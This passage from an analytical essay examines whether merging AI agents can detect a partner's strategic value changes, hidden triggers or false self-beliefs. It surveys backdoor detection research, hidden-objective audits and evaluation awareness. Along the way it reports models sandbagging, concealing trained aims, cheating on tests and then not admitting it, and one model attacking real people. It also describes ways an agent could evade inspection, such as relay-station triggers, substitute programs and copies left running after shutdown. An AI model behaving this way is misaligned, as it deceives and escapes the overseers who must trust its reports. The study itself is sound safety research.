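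A more cautious option is for an agent to commit early only to being careful. It could resolve not to think in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it understands bargaining better, and to reject any deal it recognises as exploitation. This leaves most of its choices open, although an opponent might find a form of exploitation that the agent fails to recognise.

Real agents may already have defences of this kind. Humans have pride, anger and ideas of fairness that make them risky to bully, and AIs may learn similar traits. Suppose nobody else has changed its values, but a fraction f of partners would refuse any agent that insisted on more than half. Changing values is worth 80(1 − f) dollars and staying flexible is worth 50 dollars, so staying flexible is better if f is above 0.375. Widespread stubbornness about fairness could therefore prevent a race from starting, as long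 as the agents roughly agreed about what was fair.

The ability to commit can also help agents cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists the inability to commit credibly to peaceful agreements among the main causes of damaging conflict. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) let learning agents with partly conflicting interests propose future plans and choose whether to commit to them. Agents trained with this method earned higher rewards than agents trained with the alternatives tested. However, they committed to plans they had proposed to each other, not to values they had adopted before they met.

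Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, and later work hasn't settled the question. By the argument, an agent has a motive to change its values early if it can rewrite them, expects future partners to inspect it, and thinks that few of those partners have changed their own values or would refuse to deal with it, but two such agents could end up with nothing. How many agents would act on this motive depends on what they believe about one another, which nobody can yet predict.

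## What no inspection of the present agent can establish

If A knew which partners had strategic values, it could refuse to reward them and deal normally with everyone else. But even if A could read every part of B, copy B, and run as many tests on the copies as it liked, some questions would still be open. B's past may have left no trace in B. There is no general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Some hidden mechanisms would take more computation to find than anyone could perform. And the program that A examines may not be the one that controls B's resources.

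### Identical agents with different pasts

Suppose two agents, B₁ and B₂, are in exactly the same state s on the day of the inspection. B₁ has always cared equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. B₂ used to want only thumbtacks and changed its values to win A over. No test of the present agent can tell them apart, and the proof takes two lines:

1. The result of any such test depends only on the agent's state and on what A chooses to do, so call it T(s).
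2. B₁ and B₂ are both in state s, so the result is T(s) for both.

If the test involves chance, T(s) stands for the probabilities of its results, which are also the same. Faster computers or better tools for reading minds do not change this.

This applies fully to a sincere change. An agent with a false self-belief still has a planner that ranks futures by its original values, so it isn't in the same state as an agent that always had the front. An agent with a trigger has an extra part. But a sincerely changed agent need not contain anything that an innocent one lacks. The two states would differ if B₂ carelessly left behind an old memory or a backup of its former planner, but B₂ can delete these without losing anything its plan needs.

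Their different pasts can still matter to A. In the $100 game, A had reason to refuse a partner that had made itself need $80, but refusing one that had always needed $80 cost A $20 and deterred nobody. A rule based only on the partner's present state must treat both partners the same way.

A can still make a statistical guess. Suppose one partner in ten has changed its values strategically, and that 5% of these end up in state s, because s suits A unusually well. Only 0.1% of innocent partners are in that state. The chance that a partner in state s is strategic is then

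(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.85

These numbers are invented, but they show that A's suspicion comes from what it knows about agents in general, and that it applies equally to B₁ and B₂. A strategist that foresaw this suspicion would choose a less convenient state. If strategists and innocent agents ended up in each state at the same rates, A's estimate would stay at 10% whatever it found.

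The proof concerns only the present agent, so it doesn't rule out evidence from elsewhere, such as old messages, witnesses or a provenance record. It does apply to one kind of hidden trigger, because if B put the trigger in a relay station and erased its memory of doing so, B may be in exactly the same state as an agent that changed sincerely. The evidence that could reveal the plan would then be outside B, in the relay station.

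### What Rice's theorem rules out

Discussions of how AIs might cooperate sometimes raise the possibility that an agent's willingness to keep a deal is unknowable in principle. The worry comes from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

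Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program will ever order a thumbtack. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then orders a thumbtack. The new program orders one if and only if P finishes, so the algorithm could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but A needs an answer about only one program and can decline to merge if it doesn't get one. The proof-searching programs that Critch and colleagues studied show how much depends on what an inspector does when it finds no answer. A strict program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it. A lenient program cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its limit, that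 its opponent will defect. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is too long. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Perhaps surprisingly, two lenient programs defect against each other when the limit is large, while two strict ones cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about the strict pair, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would find nothing and the programs would defect.

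A strict inspector puts the burden of proof on the agent it inspects. Critch and colleagues point out that a strict program gives no reward to an opponent made of "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. B therefore has a reason to rebuild itself in a form that allows a proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because programmers can write a particular program together with a proof of what it does, even though an arbitrary program may be impossible to analyse.

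Such a proof might be enormous, but a computer could check every step, so nobody would have to read it. Computers already check some results that AIs discover. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published cryptography results found by its AI, Claude, and according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the main claims also appeared in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *Proof of Collusion* mentions methods that could make checking easier. One turns a long proof into a form that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Another, the zero-knowledge proof, would let B prove a fact about itself without revealing anything else.

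A harder problem is deciding what B should prove. Nobody has stated "B values paperclips and thumbtacks equally" as exactly as mathematicians can usually state a conjecture. B might try to prove that, for every input, its planner chooses the action with the highest expected value of ½ × paperclips + ½ × thumbtacks, according to its model of the world. But "paperclips" here names a quantity in B's model. If the model counts thumbtacks under both names, the theorem is true but useless to A. A would need to know that the quantity tracks real paperclips, which depends on the world as well as on the program.

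A person who asked an AI for diamonds would face the same difficulty. Even a precise-sounding description like "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves many details open, and an AI that guessed them could produce something worthless. A description of a human's values, or another AI's, would have to specify far more details.

A partial proof could still be valuable. If B proved that no possible input would ever change how its planner ranks outcomes, that would rule out any trigger in its code and any doctored message meant to set one off. A could benefit from knowing that the ranking was permanent without fully understanding it. But a commenter on *Proof of Collusion* expects formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard, and most known AIs are neural networks, so B might have to become a very different kind of system before it could give such a proof.

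Undecidability therefore protects an agent with a false self-belief or an internal trigger only if A is willing to merge with something it can't analyse. An agent whose values have sincerely changed doesn't need this protection, because it could honestly prove its operating values without revealing anything more about its past.

### Triggers that are too hard to find

An actual computer has finite memory, so in theory A could find any trigger in B by checking every state B could be in. In practice this would take far too long, and there may be no shortcut. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions some planted triggers are infeasible to detect, even for someone who can read the whole model.

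A guard who watches a model while it runs has an easier job than an inspector who has to judge the whole model in advance, because the guard sees the particular input that might be the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the guard's job into a game:

1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is, and picks an ordinary function f from an agreed class of functions that answer yes or no.
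2. Chance selects one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function, f*, from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but it may disagree on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions defendable if some defense strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

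The attacker has to choose f before the trigger x* is selected at random. Suppose each function in the class answers yes on only one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that answers yes at x* and an f* that answers yes at some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that answers yes at a random input, together with an unrelated random input. The defender would then be in A's position with B₁ and B₂, and no strategy could do better than guessing.

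If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which measures how varied its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the lowest chance of losing the defender can achieve is proportional to dε, capped at the 50% it would get by guessing. Defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

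The winning strategy is to predict how a normal function would answer on the input in question. The defender bases the prediction on the suspect function's answers to a sample of inputs, which is small enough that it probably contains none the attacker altered. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions contradict the function's actual answer. In the sketch of the proof, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and the attacker can alter one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If the attacker can alter one in ten thousand, the formula gives no guarantee.

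This strategy can take an impossibly long time. Christiano and colleagues showed that a fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But they also proved that, if two cryptographic tools exist, no fast defence can do much better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes almost any practical computation. One tool is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The other is a method of obfuscation that scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a scrambled version came from.

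For some classes of functions, a quicker defence is to check how the function reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the tests and raise the alarm when there are unusually many. If the alarm is set at 30 tests, a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints triggers it for fewer than one random input in a million. But an attacker who changes the tree's answers for only a few inputs has to use a long series of tests to single them out.

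Such checks don't always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, the trigger, although no step in the calculation looks unusual. Each step receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. The formula shows a part that is active on the trigger and almost nothing else only after someone rewrites it. Christiano and colleagues want more defences of this kind, because they study triggers as an analogy for an AI that behaves well only when it seems to be in training.

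A is worse off than the defender in this game because B can choose its own trigger instead of leaving it to chance. The guard would also have to be running when the trigger fired, which is after the merger, so the two sides would have to build it into the merged agent. However, A might learn how B was made. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the secret key used to build their undefendable circuits could easily find the trigger. A full record of an AI's training may help its developers in the same way, but A has no such record of B unless B or someone else supplies it.

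These results are about functions that misbehave on rare inputs, so they apply better to hidden triggers than to false self-beliefs. If B falsely believes that its values have changed, its original values still guide every choice it makes, so A has many more chances to notice them.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a trigger without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

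The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. You want to know 38 + 45, which may be one of the bad inputs. So you pick a random number, say 71, and use the program to compute 38 + 71, which is 9, and 45 − 71, which is 74. Then you use it to compute 9 + 74 and get 83, the right answer, without ever running it on 38 + 45. One of the three answers could have been wrong, but if you repeat this with different random numbers and take the most common result, you will almost certainly be right.

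Goldwasser and colleagues applied this to machine-learning models. Their method replaces any suspect model with one that is essentially the same as a model the defender would have trusted anyway. The defender must first check that the suspect is accurate on average, which takes only a modest number of random examples. The only security assumption is that the correct answers, which come from nature and which the attacker can't influence, follow a fairly simple pattern.

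If the correct answers are close to a linear function of n quantities, for instance, the defender can avoid asking about a doubtful point. It draws two random points that lie on a straight line with the doubtful one, asks the model about those two, and uses the answers to estimate the answer at the doubtful point. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least about n examples. But the method magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within a given margin, the basic version needs the model's ordinary answers to have errors no larger than 1/(20n) times that margin. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no answers, including shallow decision trees. If the correct answers have no pattern, however, the model's answers elsewhere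 give no information about the doubtful point, and the defender gains nothing over learning everything from scratch.

In a merge, A could try to use the same method on the part of B that scores outcomes, keeping how B scores ordinary cases and discarding rare exceptions. If B has a trigger that works by changing its scores in rare situations, this would remove the trigger and leave the values B presented, which are what A was promised. However, an agent's values may not follow a simple enough pattern for this to work. The method also can't correct values that are misleading in ordinary cases, because there are no correct answers in nature about what B ought to value. If B has a false belief about itself, the method would preserve the thumbtack ranking. If B has sincerely changed, there is nothing to remove.

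### Whether the new attack on lattices helps an inspector

Claims that a trigger is undetectable depend on certain mathematical problems being hard, and in November 2026 some of these kinds of problems turned out to be easier than expected. Claude's main result was a quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Root.cz, the algorithm applies to variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two problems that use lattices with extra algebraic structure and are related to recent encryption standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the new method is far slower than existing ones at the key sizes in use, and that three other papers released with it increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

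The algorithm doesn't overturn the results described here. The result of Christiano and colleagues assumes one-way functions and obfuscation, neither of which has to be based on structured lattices. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues for removing triggers doesn't rely on any problem being hard. But the algorithm should still worry an agent that plans to hide a trigger, because the trigger has to stay hidden from the merged agent as well as from A, perhaps for a long time, and AIs can evidently find faster algorithms for problems that specialists have studied for years.

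### Which program is in control

So far we have assumed that the program A inspects is the one the other agent actually runs. Critch and colleagues assume this explicitly, since every agent in their games carries a valid copy of its own source code. Without this assumption, an AI could show its partner a cooperative program and then defect, as in an example from Nisan Stiennon. In Stiennon's analysis, the AI has proved that it possesses a program with certain properties, but cooperation also requires a proof that the AI and the program are the same.

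Inspecting a program does not establish whether it is the one running on the machines that control B's resources. That is a physical fact, so a better proof about the program would not help. Stiennon thinks B could establish it with evidence about its hardware. Until B does so, even an agent that has not modified itself can pass the inspection by submitting a substitute program.

Even if A knew that it had the real B, it would not know what B had left in its surroundings, and the speed of light limits how quickly A could find out. Suppose B sent instructions to a relay station one light year away, six months before the inspection. On the day of the inspection the message is still travelling, and A cannot learn anything about it from the station for another year and a half. A could postpone the merge until then, but it would not know whether that was long enough, because B might have used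 a station ten light years away.

In an online discussion about cooperation between AIs, one participant claimed that an advanced agent could fake any proof of its values, including its source code, and that the problem gets worse as both agents become more capable. This participant had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, but admitted that this was too strong. Another participant replied that war wastes resources, so both agents have an interest in finding a way to trust each other, and superintelligent agents would probably succeed. The first participant answered that such agents would be just as good at finding ways to cheat.

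In a sound proof system, no agent can construct a valid proof of a false statement, however intelligent it is, and a simple program can check whether a proof is valid. But B, the agent being inspected, can fake the evidence that connects a proof to a particular agent, such as a document or a machine. B can also prove something true that A, the inspector, misinterprets.

The second participant then suggested doing without such proofs. The agents could agree on a design, build a new AI in a place that both can watch, gradually hand over their resources and shut down. The participant thought the agents could arrange this joint construction so that any cheating would help the other side. The sceptic replied that one agent might fail to shut down on time, and that in business almost every deal had involved some new form of cheating. Joint construction makes it less important which program B really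 is, because B will stop running. But A would still have to get B's values from B, so a front could end up in the new AI.

B has an incentive to be honest only if A's decision depends on whether B really is honest. Suppose A is desperate enough to act on weak evidence. It half understands B, gives it a 50% chance of keeping a promise to hand over half the universe, and accepts because a quarter of the universe in expectation is better than its alternatives. Every dishonest agent that looks the same to A would then get the same deal, so B would lose nothing by breaking its promise. Although honest agents have a reason to make themselves easy to read, dishonest ones have an even stronger reason to appear so.

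The table shows how far each obstacle protects each way of preparing for an inspection.

| | B's past leaves no trace | No method can analyse every program | Some mechanisms are too hard to find | A may examine the wrong program or miss the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False self-belief | No protection, because the original values are still in B | Some, if A accepts a partner that it can't analyse | Some, if the planner is hard to interpret, but the values affect every choice | Only if B offers a substitute |
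| Hidden trigger | None for a trigger inside B; complete for one outside, if A examines only B | Some for a trigger inside B, if A accepts a partner that it can't analyse | Strong for some triggers inside B, unless A can remove them without finding them | Strong for a trigger outside B |
| Sincere change | Complete | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

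## How well present inspections find planted goals and triggers

Nobody has yet inspected an AI before a merge. But researchers have given language models hidden goals and triggers, then tested whether other people or other AIs could find them.

### Hidden goals

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earn rewards, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar exercise in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and talking to the models was again not enough to detect this.

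People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI as the inspector instead, so that they could repeat the game. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, for example, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The inspector, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

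The inspector succeeded 35.5% of the time by conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. With this tool, another AI wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under inspection continued them. This took the model outside the usual chat format, so its training not to confess may have had less effect. A related tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The models that flattered Anthropic's researchers then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the inspector the clue it needed in 29 of 32 attempts.

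Tools for reading a model's internals helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to inspect, but lowered it slightly on models given the stronger training against confessing. One tool adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest. Models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the inspector's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Some of these failures were the inspector's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One tool identified features in the model connected with competitive programming, but the inspector still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A more capable inspector would probably do better with the same tools.

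However, A would need more than success on AuditBench requires. It couldn't set the weights of a merged utility function from ten guesses about what B values if at least nine of them were wrong. The inspector's success rate also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and A wouldn't know which group B resembled.

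### Hidden triggers

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that hidden triggers in language models can survive ordinary safety training. Detection has improved since then. A Microsoft scanner from 2026, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct a trigger without prior information about the trigger or its effect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models whose triggers produced a fixed output (87.8%) and none of 13 clean models. When the trigger made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested.

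If A could find triggers 87.8% of the time, B would do better to make a sincere change than to hide a trigger. With the payoffs used earlier, B could expect 22.5 units for thumbtacks from a sincere change but only about 5.5 from a hidden trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. At that error rate, if one potential partner in ten had a trigger, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and A would lose many good merges.

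The scanner also depends on the model having memorised examples from the training that planted the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a model they had trained. If B edited its own code directly, there might be no memorised examples to find.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't need these memories. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns everything except the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and examine the ones on which the models' internal activity differs most.

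One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the suspect and the copy was about 204 standard deviations above its usual level. On prompts that were only close to the trigger, it was 3.7 above. The signal was much weaker, at 7.0 standard deviations on the trigger itself, for a model that gave slanted political advice only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The method still ranked relevant prompts far higher than chance would. An attacker who knew the method couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour.

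To use this method, A would need a trustworthy model that could learn to imitate B, and at least one test prompt that resembled the trigger. If B's trigger were an odd message from a distant relay station, A might never try anything similar.

Another detector uses the changes that training made to a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this detector flagged every model with a trigger, but also two of six clean ones. It flagged those two because they had learned at a slower rate than the clean models used to set its threshold. After the researchers corrected for this, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every trigger in that test. The models were small, and for one family the researchers had only one clean model for setting the threshold.

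A would face a worse version of this difficulty. It can't collect a set of innocent agents that developed the way B did, so it has no good way to judge how strange an innocent B would look. And to see how B's weights changed, A would need B's earlier weights, which B may have deleted.

A detector that checks each input as it arrives can also raise false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests one for models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. On models without backdoors, it flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of harmless prompts. If a merged agent handled a million harmless inputs a day, even the lower rate would mean 52,000 false alarms a day.

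Watching the model's internal activity may be more accurate. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. Given a case in which a model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, one of their probes would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. It could do so even when its training examples contained no hint of the trigger. But the probe works only at the moment the trigger fires, so it would have to be part of the merged agent, and the trigger might disable it.

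An inspector who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not know how to stop the behaviour it sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they met a certain phrase. It found internal features that distinguished prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly, but some of these features didn't control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented it. The researchers knew the phrase from the start, but A wouldn't know it.

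### What models know about their own values

B needs to believe something false about itself only if A could catch it telling an ordinary lie, and present inspectors can sometimes catch such lies. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that some models respond to dangerous requests with instructions that look harmful but don't work. These answers fooled every automated judge that read only the text, but probes of the models' internal activity detected them. To check the probes, the researchers told models to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. In the larger models, the probes reliably distinguished the deliberate errors from correct answers.

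Such a probe checks for signs of dishonesty, so B would presumably pass if it sincerely believed its false account of itself. It is less clear whether today's models have an accurate account of themselves that could be replaced with a false one.

Some evidence suggests that models can report tendencies they acquired in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses experiments in which models trained to take risks then described themselves as risk-seeking. In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different considerations. The models could report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Before a merge, an inspector would want B to report the weights it gives to paperclips and thumbtacks in much the same way.

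Other results on models' self-knowledge are less encouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some inside knowledge. In a different study, models that judged whether sentences were grammatical showed no special knowledge of the probabilities they themselves gave those sentences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that a model may describe itself accurately without looking inward. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report what they have learned, because their reports are otherwise unreliable.

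This unreliability would help B, because if honest agents often misdescribe themselves, A can't conclude that B has tampered with its self-image just because its choices don't match its description. Such mismatches may be common. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI gave five leading models 475 runs each, and all five broke the rules at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone.

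The AuditBench models that were trained not to confess admitted their tendencies before this training and mostly denied them afterwards. They may have learned to lie, or they may have lost access to the truth about themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues counted only what the models said, so their results don't distinguish lying from false self-belief.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can believe something false about the world. They trained models on documents that treated invented facts as true. Many of the resulting beliefs survived challenges, influenced the models' reasoning on related questions, and resembled genuine knowledge when probed. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were more fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. If a model's beliefs about itself behave similarly,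 B should choose a false account that fits the rest of what it knows, including its memories of its own choices.

But in today's models, a false belief about the self may become true. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the hidden tendency in half the models in AuditBench by training each one on 40,000 documents describing tests in which an imaginary AI called PRISM-4 had shown the tendency. The later training against confessing included examples of the tendency, but the documents alone made a model behave as they described when the researchers told it that it was PRISM-4. If B were built like this, it might try to make itself falsely believe that it cared about paperclips and accidentally make itself care about them.

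The nearest thing to spontaneous self-deception comes from an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the AISI test of hacking ability it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

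Pinker's strict definition of self-deception requires both an accurate and an inaccurate picture. Mythos 5 seems to have been able to produce both, but it is less clear that the accurate one controlled what appeared in its reasoning. That reasoning may just have favoured whatever let the model finish the task, as the debaters' reasoning favoured their own side. The false belief was also about the world, not the model's own values.

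### Models that notice an inspection

A can learn about B's values by offering B choices only if B thinks the choices are real. The latest models are often suspicious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was, or whether it then acted differently. The test was part of the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

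In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used the model's internal activity to link a particular choice the model made to a belief that the situation was a test. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic didn't say how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

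In a November 2026 study, OpenAI found that all six models it compared respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real work, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the difference was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, and the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

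This seems to have happened because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they realised it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the second case, they may have mistaken the warnings for such instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

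B would have an advantage over these models because it would know what A was looking for. Being aware of the test made OpenAI's models look worse than they were, but it would help B look better.

A test can also be nearly worthless if the model suspects it is being tested, even without any deception. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 forum post, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that the testing organisation Apollo Research didn't expect to learn much about the model's values without substantial further experiments.

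### How far the results apply to a merge

These experiments can't show how well an inspector would detect a sincere change of values, because they count finding a model's current tendencies as success. The AuditBench models didn't favour Russia or flatter Anthropic's researchers until someone trained them to. An inspector succeeds by finding those trained tendencies and doesn't need to learn what the models valued before. If B had sincerely adopted new values as a front, the same inspector would report those values and be scored as fully correct.

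For the other two methods, the evidence is useful but could overstate or understate how well inspection would work. Researchers usually plant a tendency with a short course of extra training, which changes only a small part of a model. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, this may make the tendency easier to find than a goal that developed gradually. B's original values would have shaped B from the start, so an inspector who relied on signs of recent training would miss them. But a planted tendency could also be harder to find, because it may appear only in rare conversations, while the original values of an agent with a false self-belief affect every choice.

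The models with planted goals or triggers didn't choose them or plan how to hide them. B could study every published detection method and prepare for each one, so the success rates probably overstate how well inspectors would find its triggers. But B's planning would leave evidence that isn't there when researchers plant a trigger. B would have to erase that evidence as well as hide the trigger, and anything it failed to erase could give it away.

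The inspectors were also much weaker than A would be. Claude Haiku 4.5 could write only 25,000 tokens, perhaps 20,000 words, before guessing, and A could spend far more effort on an inspection that decided its future. This makes the results look too pessimistic about inspection, but B would be far better at hiding things than the models in AuditBench.

Today's inspectors have one advantage over A. A developer can keep a model's training data, its earlier versions and a set of clean models for comparison, but B may have no such records, or may have rewritten them before A's inspection.

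## Merge procedures that depend less on the inspection

A may never learn from inspecting B whether B prepared for the inspection, but A also has a say in how they merge. It can choose a procedure that destroys whatever B has hidden, ask for evidence that B doesn't control, or offer terms under which B gains less from putting up a front.

### Building the merged agent together

Joint construction is the procedure closest to Dai's first proposal. A and B build a new AI while watching each other, hand it their resources and shut down.

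This stops any trigger in B's old code, but not one in a relay station. If the builders work from written utility functions, a false self-belief also loses most of its value, because the merge then gives B no more thumbtacks than a sincere change of values would.

Joint construction doesn't correct a front, because the builders give the new AI whatever values each side presents. How much this hurts A depends on what the front was for. If B took on a liking for paperclips to seem a better partner, A gets what B promised, an agent that spends half of B's share on paperclips. If B made itself unable to accept less than $80 out of $100, the builders will carry out a bargain that is bad for A.

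Either side could also cheat during the handover. In a simple model of this problem, a construction service takes a program from each player and builds one machine for each different program. Each player can then hand control of its moves to the machine. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, a player can take $1 or give the other $3. Both players submit the same program, which gives the $3 if both have handed over control and otherwise takes the dollar. If both hand over control, each gets $3. Neither player gains by holding back, because the machine would then take the dollar and leave that player with at most $1.

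A and B can apply the same idea to resources by designing the new AI to act for A alone if B fails to hand over its resources, and for B alone if A fails to. The side that goes first then loses nothing if the other backs out. This also makes a front slightly risky, because if A backs out, the new AI will use B's resources for the values B presented rather than for the thumbtacks B originally wanted.

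The two sides can reduce the risk further by transferring power gradually. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that two superintelligent AIs could supervise the building of a third and hand it power in small portions until it could carry out the deal itself. If each side has 50 units of power and hands them over in 100 steps, a side that stops early is never more than half a unit ahead.

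Suppose the rule for a broken handover is that the new AI uses everything it holds to benefit the side that didn't stop. If B stops after 80 steps, it loses the 40 units it has already put in, which is a strong reason not to stop. But the rule also gives A a reason to block B's next delivery and make B look like a cheat. Returning each side's contributions would remove that temptation, as long as the old agents still exist to receive them.

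The shutdown is probably the most dangerous moment. B could leave a copy of itself running with hidden resources and interfere with the new AI once A has shut down. Delaying the shutdown until the new AI holds nearly everything helps, since it should then be much stronger than any leftover copy. But A knows only about the resources it has observed, and B may have more.

### Letting the partner retrain the agent

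If nobody can write B's values down, the builders may have to keep B's old network. A could then retrain it to remove any triggers. If B doesn't want A to look inside the network, *Proof of Collusion* suggests homomorphic retraining, in which A specifies a general training procedure and the details of B's design stay private.

The name comes from homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, B adds a secret 37 to one of its weights before giving it to A. A subtracts 5 from the disguised number and returns it. B then subtracts the 37 and gets its original weight minus 5, and A never learns what the weight was. Retraining a whole mind this way would take vastly more computation, and *Proof of Collusion* suggests the idea as a possibility but doesn't work out a protocol.

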